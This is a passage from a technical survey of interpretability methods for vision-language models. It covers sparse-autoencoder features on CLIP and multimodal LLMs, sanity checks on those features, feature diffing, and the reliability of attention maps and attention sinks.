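If the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the three directions above and the offsets are zero, the lemon's scores are $2$, $-1$ and $-1$. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, which leaves only "yellow," and the reconstruction is exact. A yellow shirt with both concepts at strength 2 gives $x = (1,\,1.73)$ and scores of $1$, $1$ and $-2$. The correct two features are active, but at half their true strength, because their directions aren't perpendicular.

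With a different dictionary that has one feature for "yellow shirt" along $(0.5,\,0.87)$, the autoencoder can rebuild the vector exactly at a penalty of $2\lambda$. Separate features for "yellow" and "shirt" would need strength 2 each, for a penalty of $4\lambda$. If those two directions were at right angles, the merged feature's penalty would be $2.83\lambda$, still below $4\lambda$. So if yellow shirts are common in the training pictures, merging two concepts that people keep separate can lower the loss.

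*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of three known failures. The other two are that one concept splits across several features, and that a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specialized feature covers. All three can also occur with text, because nothing in the loss refers to meaning.

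### CLIP features that respond to one modality

Pach and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and introduced a score for how monosemantic a feature is, or how far it responds to a single concept. The score is high when the images that strongly activate a feature resemble each other, and they checked it against human judgments. They also used the features to steer vision-language models, and inserted and removed concepts more successfully than with an older method based on average differences between vectors.

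These edits can be imprecise. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) later used this kind of steering to remove one object from the model's description of each of 100 photographs. The object disappeared in 95 cases, but in 84 of those the model also described new details that were not in the picture.

Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on CLIP's image and text vectors together and found that most features were active for only one of the two, even though CLIP places both in a shared space. A feature that responds to both pictures of dogs and captions about dogs would be an exception. But many of the single-modality features encoded more than whether a vector came from an image or from text. The researchers identified pairs of image and text features that connect the same concept across modalities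 by checking which features were active on matching images and texts, and whether their directions were aligned.

The yellow shirt example suggests one reason for these single-modality features. Every image vector contains the component that separates images from text, so "dog" and "image" occur together in every picture of a dog, and one merged feature may represent them more efficiently than two. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that corresponding image and text features share a direction. Image and text features may overlap more inside a language model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, for most classes examined in LLaVA-1.5, images and text about the same class shared some of their most active features, but it describes this evidence as preliminary and qualitative.

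### Visual tokens in a text autoencoder

The features of an autoencoder trained on a language model's text vectors already have written descriptions. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features also describe visual tokens. They trained only a linear connector between a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it, Google's small chat model. Because the language model never changed, any resemblance between visual tokens and its text features had to come from the connector or from the model's ordinary text processing.

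The resulting model answered 39.6 percent of questions correctly on the GQA benchmark, compared with 62.0 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Venhoff and colleagues passed each layer's visual tokens through Gemma's existing autoencoder for that layer. Using 5,000 examples, they measured the reconstruction error and the share of features that were active. On another 1,000, they removed very common features, took the three most active remaining ones in each image, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions matched something in the picture. In the early layers, the reconstructions were poor, many features were active and few descriptions matched. All three measures improved and leveled off around layer 18 of 26.

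They conclude that the encoder's output fits the middle and later layers of the language model better than the early ones. Early visual tokens may still have readable content that the layer 2 autoencoder misses, because it contains only features that text has at layer 2, and Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input resemble word vectors from much later layers. The error measure also grows with the square of a vector's length, and visual tokens tend to have long vectors.

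Kravets and colleagues found the same late improvement in two Gemma models but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the visual tokens never came to resemble text. The tokens' reconstruction error stayed high, and few feature descriptions matched at any layer.

### Do the features pass basic checks?

Similar-looking photographs can make a feature seem meaningful without showing that the autoencoder found anything a simpler method would have missed. Several groups compared autoencoders with simpler methods in 2026, mostly on vision encoders.

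In September, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from language research that measures whether a written explanation predicts when a feature is active. They cut each picture into a 4-by-4 grid and used LLaVA-1.5 to caption every piece. A language model received the captions for five pictures and the feature's activations, and guessed the common concept. It then used this guess to predict the activations on five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

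They applied this test and several standard measures to three types of autoencoder, trained on three vision encoders with three image collections. All of them reconstructed well, explaining 89 to 99 percent of the variance. The table shows the average of the nine results for each type. "Standard" autoencoders use the loss given above, and matching pursuit autoencoders choose their features one after another.

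| Autoencoder | Share of features active | Monosemanticity score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Matching pursuit ranks best on the explanation score and worst on Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score. Across all 27 results, the two scores did not correlate, and neither correlated strongly with any standard measure. A researcher could therefore make any of the three types look best or worst by choosing the measure.

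The explanation score relies on captions that lose visual detail, so a low score may come from a poor caption rather than a poor feature. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the score with the judgments of 16 people, but only for two features ("branches" and "water"). The correlation was 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Two of the three autoencoder types were also hardly sparse, which may explain some of the poor results. Chiaburu and colleagues mention a score of about 0.15 for features of a text model, so these results don't show that visual features are less interpretable than textual ones, though the models and tests differ too much for a close comparison.

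Klotz and colleagues avoided generated explanations by using concepts that people had already annotated, such as the patterns and colors of birds in photographs. They treated each feature as on or off and used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well it matched each annotation. Since a concept such as "striped belly" may be split between features, they also allowed combinations of up to three.

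They then compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The monosemanticity score, averaged over features, barely differed among the three. The untrained autoencoder did better than the trained ones on another measure, which checks whether similar images stay close together. However, Pach and colleagues had designed the monosemanticity score for single features, not for rating a whole autoencoder. The match with human annotations did drop clearly without training.

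Like a probe, a feature can match its labels through a shortcut, so Klotz and colleagues also edited the pictures. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird while keeping its pose and background, and checked the results with a classifier and by hand. If the belly changes from solid to striped, the "striped" features should turn on and the "solid" features should turn off. Averaged over all pairs, the score is

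$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}},$$

so a perfect response gives $1 - (-1) = 2$. Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored near zero.

As TopK autoencoders for the bird pictures grew toward 4,096 features, their features generally matched the annotations better but responded much worse to the edits, a problem that matching alone missed. A larger dictionary offers more chances to find a feature that happens to fit the labels. Every type of autoencoder matched the annotations much worse than linear probes trained on the same vectors, so the vectors contain information about these concepts that the autoencoders did not isolate.

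*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP, after running similar tests on language models. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and trained features were not always clearly distinguishable from random ones.

Even a meaningful feature may exist only in one training run. Earlier research had found that two autoencoders trained on the same vectors, but from different random starting points, learn partly different features. In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching features at least have the same effect on the model. Li removed a feature from one layer of a vision encoder, separately removed its closest match from another training run, and compared the resulting changes $\delta$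 and $\delta'$ in the encoder's output:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. The table gives results for 2,560 pairs in each setting.

| Encoder and layer | Features in autoencoder | Active per token | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
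| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

When Li shuffled the matches or used an autoencoder with random directions, no pair passed. The features are therefore clearly more than noise, but anyone who names a feature from one run and uses it to edit the model should check that another run gives the same result. Combining several features from the second run hardly helped, so most of the failures can't be explained by one feature splitting into several. The autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images, and more data might make them more stable. Papadimitriou and colleagues had also found that the most active features were stable across runs.

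### Training for cleaner features

An ordinary autoencoder treats each patch as a separate example, although neighboring patches often show the same object. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), Liao, Yang and Wei use this structure in training. They group the patches of an image by how much they attend to each other and how close together they are. If $s_j^g$ is the strength of feature $j$ in region $g$, one added penalty is

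$$L_{\text{exclusive}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_g |s_j^g|\Big)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of features. Before dividing by $N$, a feature with strength 1 in each of three regions costs 9, while three features that each cover one region cost 3 in total. A second penalty encourages the patches within a region to share a small set of features.

On layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-fitting region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Part of this gain is built in, because the regions come from the same grouping method that the training uses. For an ordinary autoencoder, Liao and colleagues also report monosemanticity scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text, and take the gap as a sign that single visual concepts are harder to learn. But the scores are based on similarities between examples, which are not comparable between images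 and text.

Other researchers train for features that images and text share. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* assumes that a shared concept has the same average energy in both modalities, and its aligned autoencoder encourages this during training. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) change CLIP itself by expanding its final vector from 768 to 55,296 numbers, setting negative values to zero, and training with CLIP's usual objective. Only 0.66 percent of the numbers, about 365 per input, remain nonzero, so no separate autoencoder is necessary.

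Sparse CLIP averaged 75.6 percent on six standard classification benchmarks, while an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison averaged 75.1 percent. Sparse CLIP did worse at finding the right image for a caption, scoring 43.7 percent against 45.5. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because it concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. Its wider final layer adds 14 percent more parameters to the image encoder, so the better classification results may not come from sparsity.

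Most of Sparse CLIP's features respond to both images and text, in contrast to Papadimitriou and colleagues' result for ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues can therefore name a feature by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and taking the words that activate the feature most. One feature responds to the names of British cities and to pictures of British money, buildings and food. Most features already responded to both modalities after 1 percent of training, but their meanings could still change, as when one went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham."

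Qin and colleagues also built a vision-language model on Sparse CLIP and steered its answers by increasing or decreasing feature activations before the connector. Changing one or two features worked best, and stronger edits often made the answers abnormally long. They note that findings from Sparse CLIP don't directly apply to existing CLIP models.

Kravets and colleagues leave the encoder and language model frozen and change how the connector learns. Their method, VISTA, uses the same setup as Venhoff and colleagues but adds the error of the text autoencoder to the training loss:

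$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(h^\ell) - h^\ell \big\rVert^2,$$

where $h^\ell$ holds the visual tokens at layer $\ell$ and $M$ is a chosen set of layers. The connector thus learns to produce visual tokens that text features can rebuild. On average, feature descriptions matched the picture more than three times as often as before, and LLaMA's visual tokens now resembled text too.

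A feature can correctly name an object in the picture but be most active on a visual token somewhere else. For each feature that named an object in the picture, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the most active visual token lay on that object. With the Gemma-2-2b language model, it did in 93 percent of cases for the DINOv2 encoder, 70 percent for I-JEPA, and only 20 percent for CLIP. For example, a CLIP token in the background could activate the feature for "cat." Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low rate to its training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image.

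The difference between encoders mattered when the researchers edited the visual tokens on one object to replace it with another. A language model judged 100 attempts for each encoder and counted an attempt as a full success if the new object replaced the old one in the description and nothing else was invented.

| Encoder and training | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
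| DINOv2 with VISTA | 59 | 28 | 13 |
| DINOv2 without VISTA | 3 | 0 | 97 |
| CLIP with VISTA | 7 | 4 | 89 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the text features affect the answer in a model trained with VISTA. The failure without VISTA means we can't assume the same features affect the answer in ordinary models. VISTA also made Gemma-2-2b slightly worse on most benchmarks, though it improved most of LLaMA's results.

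### What changes when a language model learns to see?

Researchers can also compare features before and after a language model learns to use images. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) started with autoencoders for Llama 3.1 and continued training them on a vision-language model built from that model. This worked better than starting from random values. In August 2026, a group at Oxford developed the idea into MMDiff. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B.

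Because the second autoencoder starts from the first, feature number 387 in one should correspond to number 387 in the other. MMDiff compares their directions with

$$c_f = \cos\big(d_f^{\text{before}},\, d_f^{\text{after}}\big)$$

and keeps the quarter of features that changed most, provided they are also active when the model answers questions about images. To find features for spatial relations, for example, it then selects those that are active much more often on questions with words such as "left" or "behind." A last filter replaces these questions with neutral prompts and keeps only features that remain active, since the others may respond to the words rather than the picture.

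Batra and colleagues tested a selected feature by removing its direction $v_f$ from the vectors at every text position and in every layer:

$$y' = y - (y \cdot v_f)\,v_f .$$

They also varied the selection rule in PaliGemma 2. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| How they chose the features | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
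| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Also active with neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions and changed by training | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All filters together | −12.3 | −0.1 |

With all filters, the method found some features that matter mainly for spatial questions, whereas without the comparison between the two autoencoders it found features that the model needs for almost everything. The corresponding drops on spatial questions were 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE and 14.6 in InternVL3.5. In PaliGemma 2, five features for reading text gave an average drop of 16.9 points on reading tasks.

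A typical feature has a smaller effect than these averages suggest. For spatial questions, they cover only the eight or ten features with the largest drops in each model, from a pool of about 1,400 in PaliGemma 2, and Batra and colleagues tested each feature on the questions that activated it most. In their safety tests on requests that are harmful only in combination with the picture, removing a single feature from PaliGemma 2 lowered the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 9.7 points across all 1,061 candidates, compared with 18 to 28 points for the best feature in each category. In a minority of cases, removing a feature made the model's output collapse instead of making the model refuse.

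An autoencoder trained from scratch on LLaVA-MORE did much worse. Its ten top-ranked features were active on every spatial example, and removing them changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. Batra and colleagues take this as evidence that the comparison with the original language model is necessary. But without an earlier version to compare with, they could select features only by how often each one was active, and a better selection rule might find useful features in the same autoencoder.

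They also removed PaliGemma 2's spatial features from an earlier checkpoint, which had learned to process images but had not yet gone through instruction tuning. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points there and 12.3 points in the finished model. They conclude that the model mostly acquires these features during multimodal fine-tuning and does not inherit them from the language model. But the earlier checkpoint was already a vision-language model, so the comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that the features become more important during the last stage of training. The drop may also have been smaller in the earlier checkpoint because it was less accurate on the spatial questions before the features were removed.

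MMDiff's features come from the text positions. Batra and colleagues also tried training on the visual tokens, but this changed the feature directions so much in the early layers that the before-and-after comparison became less reliable.

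## Do attention maps show what the model is looking at?

Researchers use features and probes to find out what a vector encodes. Many users of vision-language models just want to know which part of the picture an answer came from. The usual tool is an attention map, which needs only one pass through the model and no extra training.

### How 589,824 weights become one heat map

LLaVA-1.5-7B predicts the word for the color of the man's shirt from the last position of the prompt. At that position, each of the 32 heads in each of the 32 layers assigns a weight to each of the 576 visual tokens. That position therefore has 32 × 32 × 576 = 589,824 weights on the image, but a heat map can show only one value per visual token, or 576 in total.

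The simplest recipe averages over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads,

$$m_j = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} a_{ij}^{\ell,h},$$

arranges the averages in a 24-by-24 grid, stretches the grid over the picture and rescales it so that the largest value gets the brightest color.

Each step in making an attention map loses information. After rescaling, the map for a word that gives the image 2 percent of its attention can look as bright as the map for a word that gives it 60 percent. Smoothly stretching the map over the image makes it look more detailed than the patches are. The map also highlights a token's original position in the image, although the vision encoder may have moved information into that token from elsewhere.

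Averaging across heads distorts the map most, because heads do different jobs. Suppose one head puts half of its attention on the sleeve, and the other 1,023 heads each put 5 percent of theirs on the same corner token. The average is about 0.0005 for the sleeve and 0.05 for the corner, so the corner appears about a hundred times brighter.

In *Bits, Not Boxes*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six models about objects in photographs and checked whether the brightest token of the averaged attention map lay on the object. It did 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random map. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest token was the one in the top left corner for 89 percent of the questions.

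Attention maps differ between layers as well as between heads. *SAGE* (2026) compares maps for several prompts about the same picture. In the early and final layers, attention concentrates on nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while in the middle layers it changes with the prompt. An average over all layers therefore mixes patterns that depend on the prompt with patterns that don't.

### Attention rollout

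An averaged map also ignores indirect routes. A word may read from one visual token that has itself read from another. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to follow these routes. For each layer, it averages the heads into one matrix $\bar{A}^{\ell}$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and halves the result so that each row still sums to one. It then multiplies the layers together:

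$$\tilde{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{A}^{\ell} + I\big), \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{L}\,\tilde{A}^{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}^{1}.$$

Suppose a word gives token A 40 percent of its attention in layer 2, and token A gives token B 50 percent of its attention in layer 1. Halving these weights gives 0.20 and 0.25, so this route adds 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the word's score for B, even if the word never attended to B.

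Rollout gives equal weight to what a layer adds and what the vector already held. This is a poor assumption for visual tokens, which change little from layer to layer in several of the models described earlier. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward layers and still averages over heads.

Language models pose a further problem. The first position in the sequence can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it in the calculation stays there. As more layers are multiplied, more weight drifts toward the start of the sequence, regardless of the picture. A vision encoder has no such drift, but multiplying many layers makes the rows of $R$ increasingly alike, until every patch has nearly the same map. Yang and colleagues, who use rollout to help label features in Gemma 3, apply it only to the last layers of the encoder and keep only the heads with the most concentrated attention.

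*AnswerMap* (2026) describes two tests of such maps, with Qwen3-VL-4B as the main model. In one, the model points to an object, and the score is the probability that the map ranks that point above a random one. In the other, the researchers gray out the eighth of the picture where the map is brightest and count how many correct answers change. The paper also proposes an alternative, also called AnswerMap, which divides the picture into eight rows and eight columns. It shows the model each strip by itself and asks whether the strip contains what the question is about. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. The method uses no internal vectors.

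| Map | Agreement with the model's pointing | Answers changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, selected layer | 0.38 | 18.8% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.46 | 18.3% |
| Attention rollout | 0.46 | 9.5% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% |
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4% |

Attention rollout matched the model's pointing slightly less well than a random map did, and it was only slightly better than random on the deletion test. Raw attention also failed the pointing test, but deleting its brightest regions changed more than twice as many answers as deleting random regions, so it contains some information about which regions affect the model's answers. The comparison may understate how well attention can perform, because the layer selected as the best matched the model's pointing less well than the last layer did.

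### A weight is not an effect

Even a complete record of the weights would leave out part of what a head does. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so the amount that token $j$ contributes is

$$c_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert ,$$

where $W_O$ is the matrix with which the head writes its result. Suppose a head gives a patch of sky a weight of 0.30 and the sleeve a weight of 0.05. If the transformed value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2, the sky adds a vector of length 0.03 and the sleeve adds one of length 0.10. The sky is six times brighter on the map but contributes less than a third as much.

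Length is not the same as effect either. A long contribution may cancel against another head's, or point in a direction that hardly changes the scores for the possible answers. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, therefore estimate how much the score of a particular word would fall if a head could not attend to certain visual tokens. If $G_j$ is the rate at which the word's score rises with the weight on token $j$, and $\bar{G}$ is the average of these rates weighted by attention, the estimated fall for a set of tokens $S$ is

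$$\Delta(S) \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in S} a_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in S} a_j}.$$

The subtraction is necessary because the weights must sum to one. When a head can't attend to one token, its attention goes to the others, so a token matters only if it supports the word more than the others would. A token whose $G_j$ equals the average scores zero, even if its weight is large.

For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, this rule kept 71 of the 1,024 heads. Wahba and colleagues found that, in six models, blocking the visual attention of the selected heads affected the predicted words more than blocking heads chosen by five other rules. The score is less reliable in the early layers because it measures the effect on a word with the logit lens, which may not fit those layers.

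Their maps also show that the map for a word may not match that word's meaning. In a caption about a woman in a green vest leading a horse, the map for the "a" before "horse" already highlights the animal. The model apparently uses the horse when predicting the article, so a bright region on a function word's map isn't necessarily an error.

The gap between attention weight and effect also appears in text-only models. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights could give the same prediction in text classifiers, and Serrano and Smith found that weights predicted the importance of words only roughly. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each example while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so no trained model had produced the alternatives.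 They also argued that a second possible explanation does not refute the first, and that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation. The weights may be enough for a plausible account, but identifying the actual cause requires testing them.

Those classifiers had a single attention step close to the output. A vision-language model has a thousand heads spread over dozens of layers, so the reply gives less support to an averaged heat map than to the classifiers' maps. Readers can notice when a map of text highlights something as uninformative as a comma, but a bright spot in the background of a photograph can look like evidence of what the model used.

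### Attention sinks in the image

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied irrelevant bright spots on the attention maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B and five other models. When the text token was "knife" or "cup," the map highlighted the relevant object, but it also highlighted a few unrelated visual tokens, which stayed in the same places whatever the word. Text models have similar tokens, called attention sinks. For example, the marker at the start of the text attracts a large share of attention although it means nothing.

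Sinks arise partly because attention weights must sum to one. As *Let ViT Speak* (2026) explains, a head has to distribute all of its attention even when no token is relevant. By putting that attention on a token with a small value vector, the head can add almost nothing.

Kang and colleagues found that visual sinks share a signature with the start marker. Both have extreme values in the same few of the vector's dimensions, which depend on the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. For a vector $x$ with $D = 4{,}096$ numbers, they compute

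$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

and call a token a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. At that threshold, a single dimension accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length (400 of 4,096). The extreme values appear in layer 2 and persist to the end. In photographs from Pascal VOC, 90.5 percent of the sinks lay in the background, compared with 82.9 percent of all visual tokens, so sinks favor the background only slightly.

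To test whether the model needs these tokens, Kang and colleagues blocked all text positions from attending to them in every layer by setting the scores before the softmax to minus infinity. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens. They ran both versions on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Performance dropped significantly when they blocked random tokens but changed little when they blocked the sinks. The sinks' average contribution, measured as attention weight times transformed vector, was also much lower than that of other visual tokens.

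The control is imperfect because the researchers drew new random tokens at every layer, whereas the sinks mostly stay the same. The drop is also surprising if there are only a handful of sinks, since LLaVA lost just 2.6 points on other benchmarks when Fan and colleagues removed half of its informative tokens. The block applied only to text positions, so later visual tokens could still read from the sinks and pass the information on. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

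They then moved 60 percent of the attention on sinks to other visual tokens, but only in heads that already concentrated on those other tokens. LLaVA's accuracy on GQA rose from 62.0 to 63.5 percent, and most other scores improved slightly. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer answer and scored zero. Some of the attention on sinks is evidently necessary, and it may keep certain heads inactive.

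### Sinks that start in the vision encoder

Vision encoders also have attention sinks. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2024) described patches, mostly in uniform background areas, whose vectors were much longer than the rest. These vectors had lost much of the detail about their own patch but held information about the whole image, which the encoder seemed to be storing in uninformative patches. When Darcet and colleagues retrained the encoders with a few register tokens, extra learned inputs that correspond to no patch, the long vectors appeared at the registers instead, and the attention maps over the patches became cleaner.

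LLaVA's CLIP encoder has no registers, so its long vectors go into the language model with the rest. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to them there. Most patches leave the encoder with a vector shorter than 60, but typically three to five per image exceed 100. Over 1,000 questions, each of these inherited sinks received an average of 1.13 percent of the attention in LLaVA's language model, compared with 1.27 percent for each sink that arose in the language model and 0.15 percent for each other visual token. The two kinds of sink also have extreme values in different dimensions. For the inherited sinks, these are 982, 2494 and 3263, which do not include the two that Kang and colleagues used.

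To find out what the inherited sinks encode, Luo and colleagues trained linear probes on the average of an image's sinks and, for comparison, on the average of five other tokens chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy for CLIP.

| Property | Sinks | Other tokens | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.5% | 51.2% | 10% |
| Brightness of the scene | 65.3% | 36.1% | 25% |
| Number of objects | 55.5% | 44.7% | 25% |
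| Quadrant that contains the object | 31.0% | 29.5% | 25% |

The sinks clearly hold information about the scene as a whole, but little about where things are. The comparison somewhat exaggerates their advantage, because five random tokens may all miss the object. Averaging all the ordinary tokens would have been a harder test.

Luo and colleagues also argue that inherited sinks help with global questions, such as those about a simple diagram, but can make answers to local ones worse. They retrained LLaVA with separate connectors for the two kinds of token and then supplied only one kind at a time.

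| Visual tokens supplied | Geometry (MathVista, percent) | Code reasoning (MME, out of 200) | Position (MME, out of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.4 | 55.0 | 136.7 |
| Inherited sinks only | 28.9 | 72.5 | 63.3 |
| All except inherited sinks | 21.8 | 57.5 | 141.7 |

The position scores are good evidence that a few sinks can't replace the other tokens on a local task. The evidence for global tasks is weaker. Random guessing gets about 75 on an MME task, so none of the three versions could do code reasoning. The sinks only brought the score back toward chance. For geometry, a test with a blank image would show whether the sinks helped or the model answered better from the text once most of the image was gone.

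These findings conflict little with Kang and colleagues' measurements. Kang and colleagues selected sinks using the dimensions in which the language model's own sinks stand out, so their test provides little evidence about inherited sinks, which stand out in other dimensions. POPE's questions are also about single objects, and Luo and colleagues expect inherited sinks to be least useful for questions of that kind. But the broader claim that visual sinks are dispensable does conflict with the probe results. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between the two origins, and reports that sinks carry information about the whole scene but can suppress fine local evidence.

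Kang and colleagues have the better method for judging importance. Luo and colleagues treat 1.13 percent of attention as a sign that inherited sinks are important, but an attention weight alone can't establish this.

The sink tokens that Fan and colleagues found in LLaVA are harder to reconcile with this, because they hardly varied between images and so seem unable to encode whether the picture shows a cat. But even with a cosine similarity of 0.98, two vectors of equal length differ by a fifth of that length, and if the vectors are very long, a probe may be able to detect the difference. The two groups of researchers may also have selected partly different tokens.

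### What makes a visual token a sink?

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general way to identify sinks in ten newer models. They defined a sink as a visual token that lies outside the object in question and receives at least 100 times its equal share of the attention on the image. The length of a token's vector separated sinks from other tokens in some model families but not in others. The direction of a token's key separated them in every model with strong sinks. The keys of visual sinks point the same way as the key of the text sink, the text position that attracts the most attention.

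They tested this by editing keys in four models. When they gave eight random visual tokens the text sink's key, those tokens took 91 to 97 percent of the attention on the image. A random key of the same length gave them at most 9 percent. To remove sinks, they moved each sink's key along the text sink's direction $\hat{u}$ until it matched the median visual token:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(k_j \cdot \hat{u} - \mathrm{median}_m\,(k_m \cdot \hat{u})\big)\,\hat{u}.$$

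The freed attention went back to the text sink instead of spreading over the picture. Accuracy changed by at most three points, because the image sinks had contributed little. They held 29 to 77 percent of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the length of the attention output. The maps changed far more than the answers. The table shows how often the most-attended visual token lay on the object in question.

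| Model | Attention on the image held by sinks | On the object, before edit | On the object, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% | 47% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% | 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1% | 0% |

After the edit, the object became the brightest spot because the sinks no longer outranked it, not because it gained attention. The useful signal was therefore already in the attention weights. The sinks seem to come mainly from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder with different language models, but sinks receive 2 percent of the image attention in the first and 24 percent in the second.

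Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models do not "see" their visual sinks. This does not settle whether the same is true of LLaVA's inherited sinks, because 1.13 percent is only six or seven times an equal share among 576 tokens, far below the threshold of 100.

Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only within a sliding window, and the text sink is often too far back for the question's tokens to attend to. Visual tokens act as sinks in these layers instead, but their value vectors have ordinary length and make up most of what the layers add. Removing these sinks changed the output noticeably and did not make the attention map cleaner. Whether a large weight on an unrelated patch affects the output may therefore depend on the model.

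### Cross-attention layers and two-way attention

Models with separate cross-attention layers, such as Flamingo, raise the same problem in a different form. Because the weights in those layers cover only image vectors, a head with nothing to look for has no text sink to fall back on. The result on Gemma-4 suggests that some image vectors would then act as sinks, though that model has a different design and the comparison is only indirect. The learned gate, if there is one, can scale the whole output down, but this doesn't show in the weights. A map from a cross-attention layer is therefore better at comparing patches with each other than at showing how much the image mattered. (Researchers have sorted the heads of BLIP's cross-attention layers by function, which is a matter of how visual information reaches the answer.)

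*Let ViT Speak* notes that when the encoder and decoder are cleanly separated, attention sinks stay largely on the decoder's side and do less harm to the encoder's vectors.

Other models, such as Gemma 3 (described by Yang and colleagues), let visual tokens attend to each other in both directions inside the language model. With one-way attention, early tokens tend to become attention sinks because every later position can attend to them. Two-way attention gives no position this advantage, so sinks can appear anywhere in the picture. In the model from *Let ViT Speak*, which uses two-way attention over the image and one-way attention over the text, sinks still behaved more like those of a language model. Two-way attention also lets a token in the upper left collect information from the lower right in any layer. When a word later attends to that token, the map marks the upper left, even though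 the information may have come from the lower right.

### When maps find the right place

Sinks depend little on the question, which suggests a way to remove them without having to identify them. Fu, Huang and colleagues run the model twice on the same picture, once with the question and once with a neutral request for a general description. Within each head, they divide the attention on the image by its total, which gives shares $P(j)$ that sum to one, and compute

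$$d(j) = \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{question}}(j)}{P_{\text{neutral}}(j)}.$$

A sink that holds 20 percent of the attention under both prompts gets a score of 0. If the sleeve's share rises from 0.1 to 0.8 percent, its score is 3, because the share has doubled three times. The sleeve outranks the sink, although its share is still much smaller. This works because the image comes before the text, so the visual tokens have the same keys in both runs. Anything that raises a key's attention from every query therefore cancels out.

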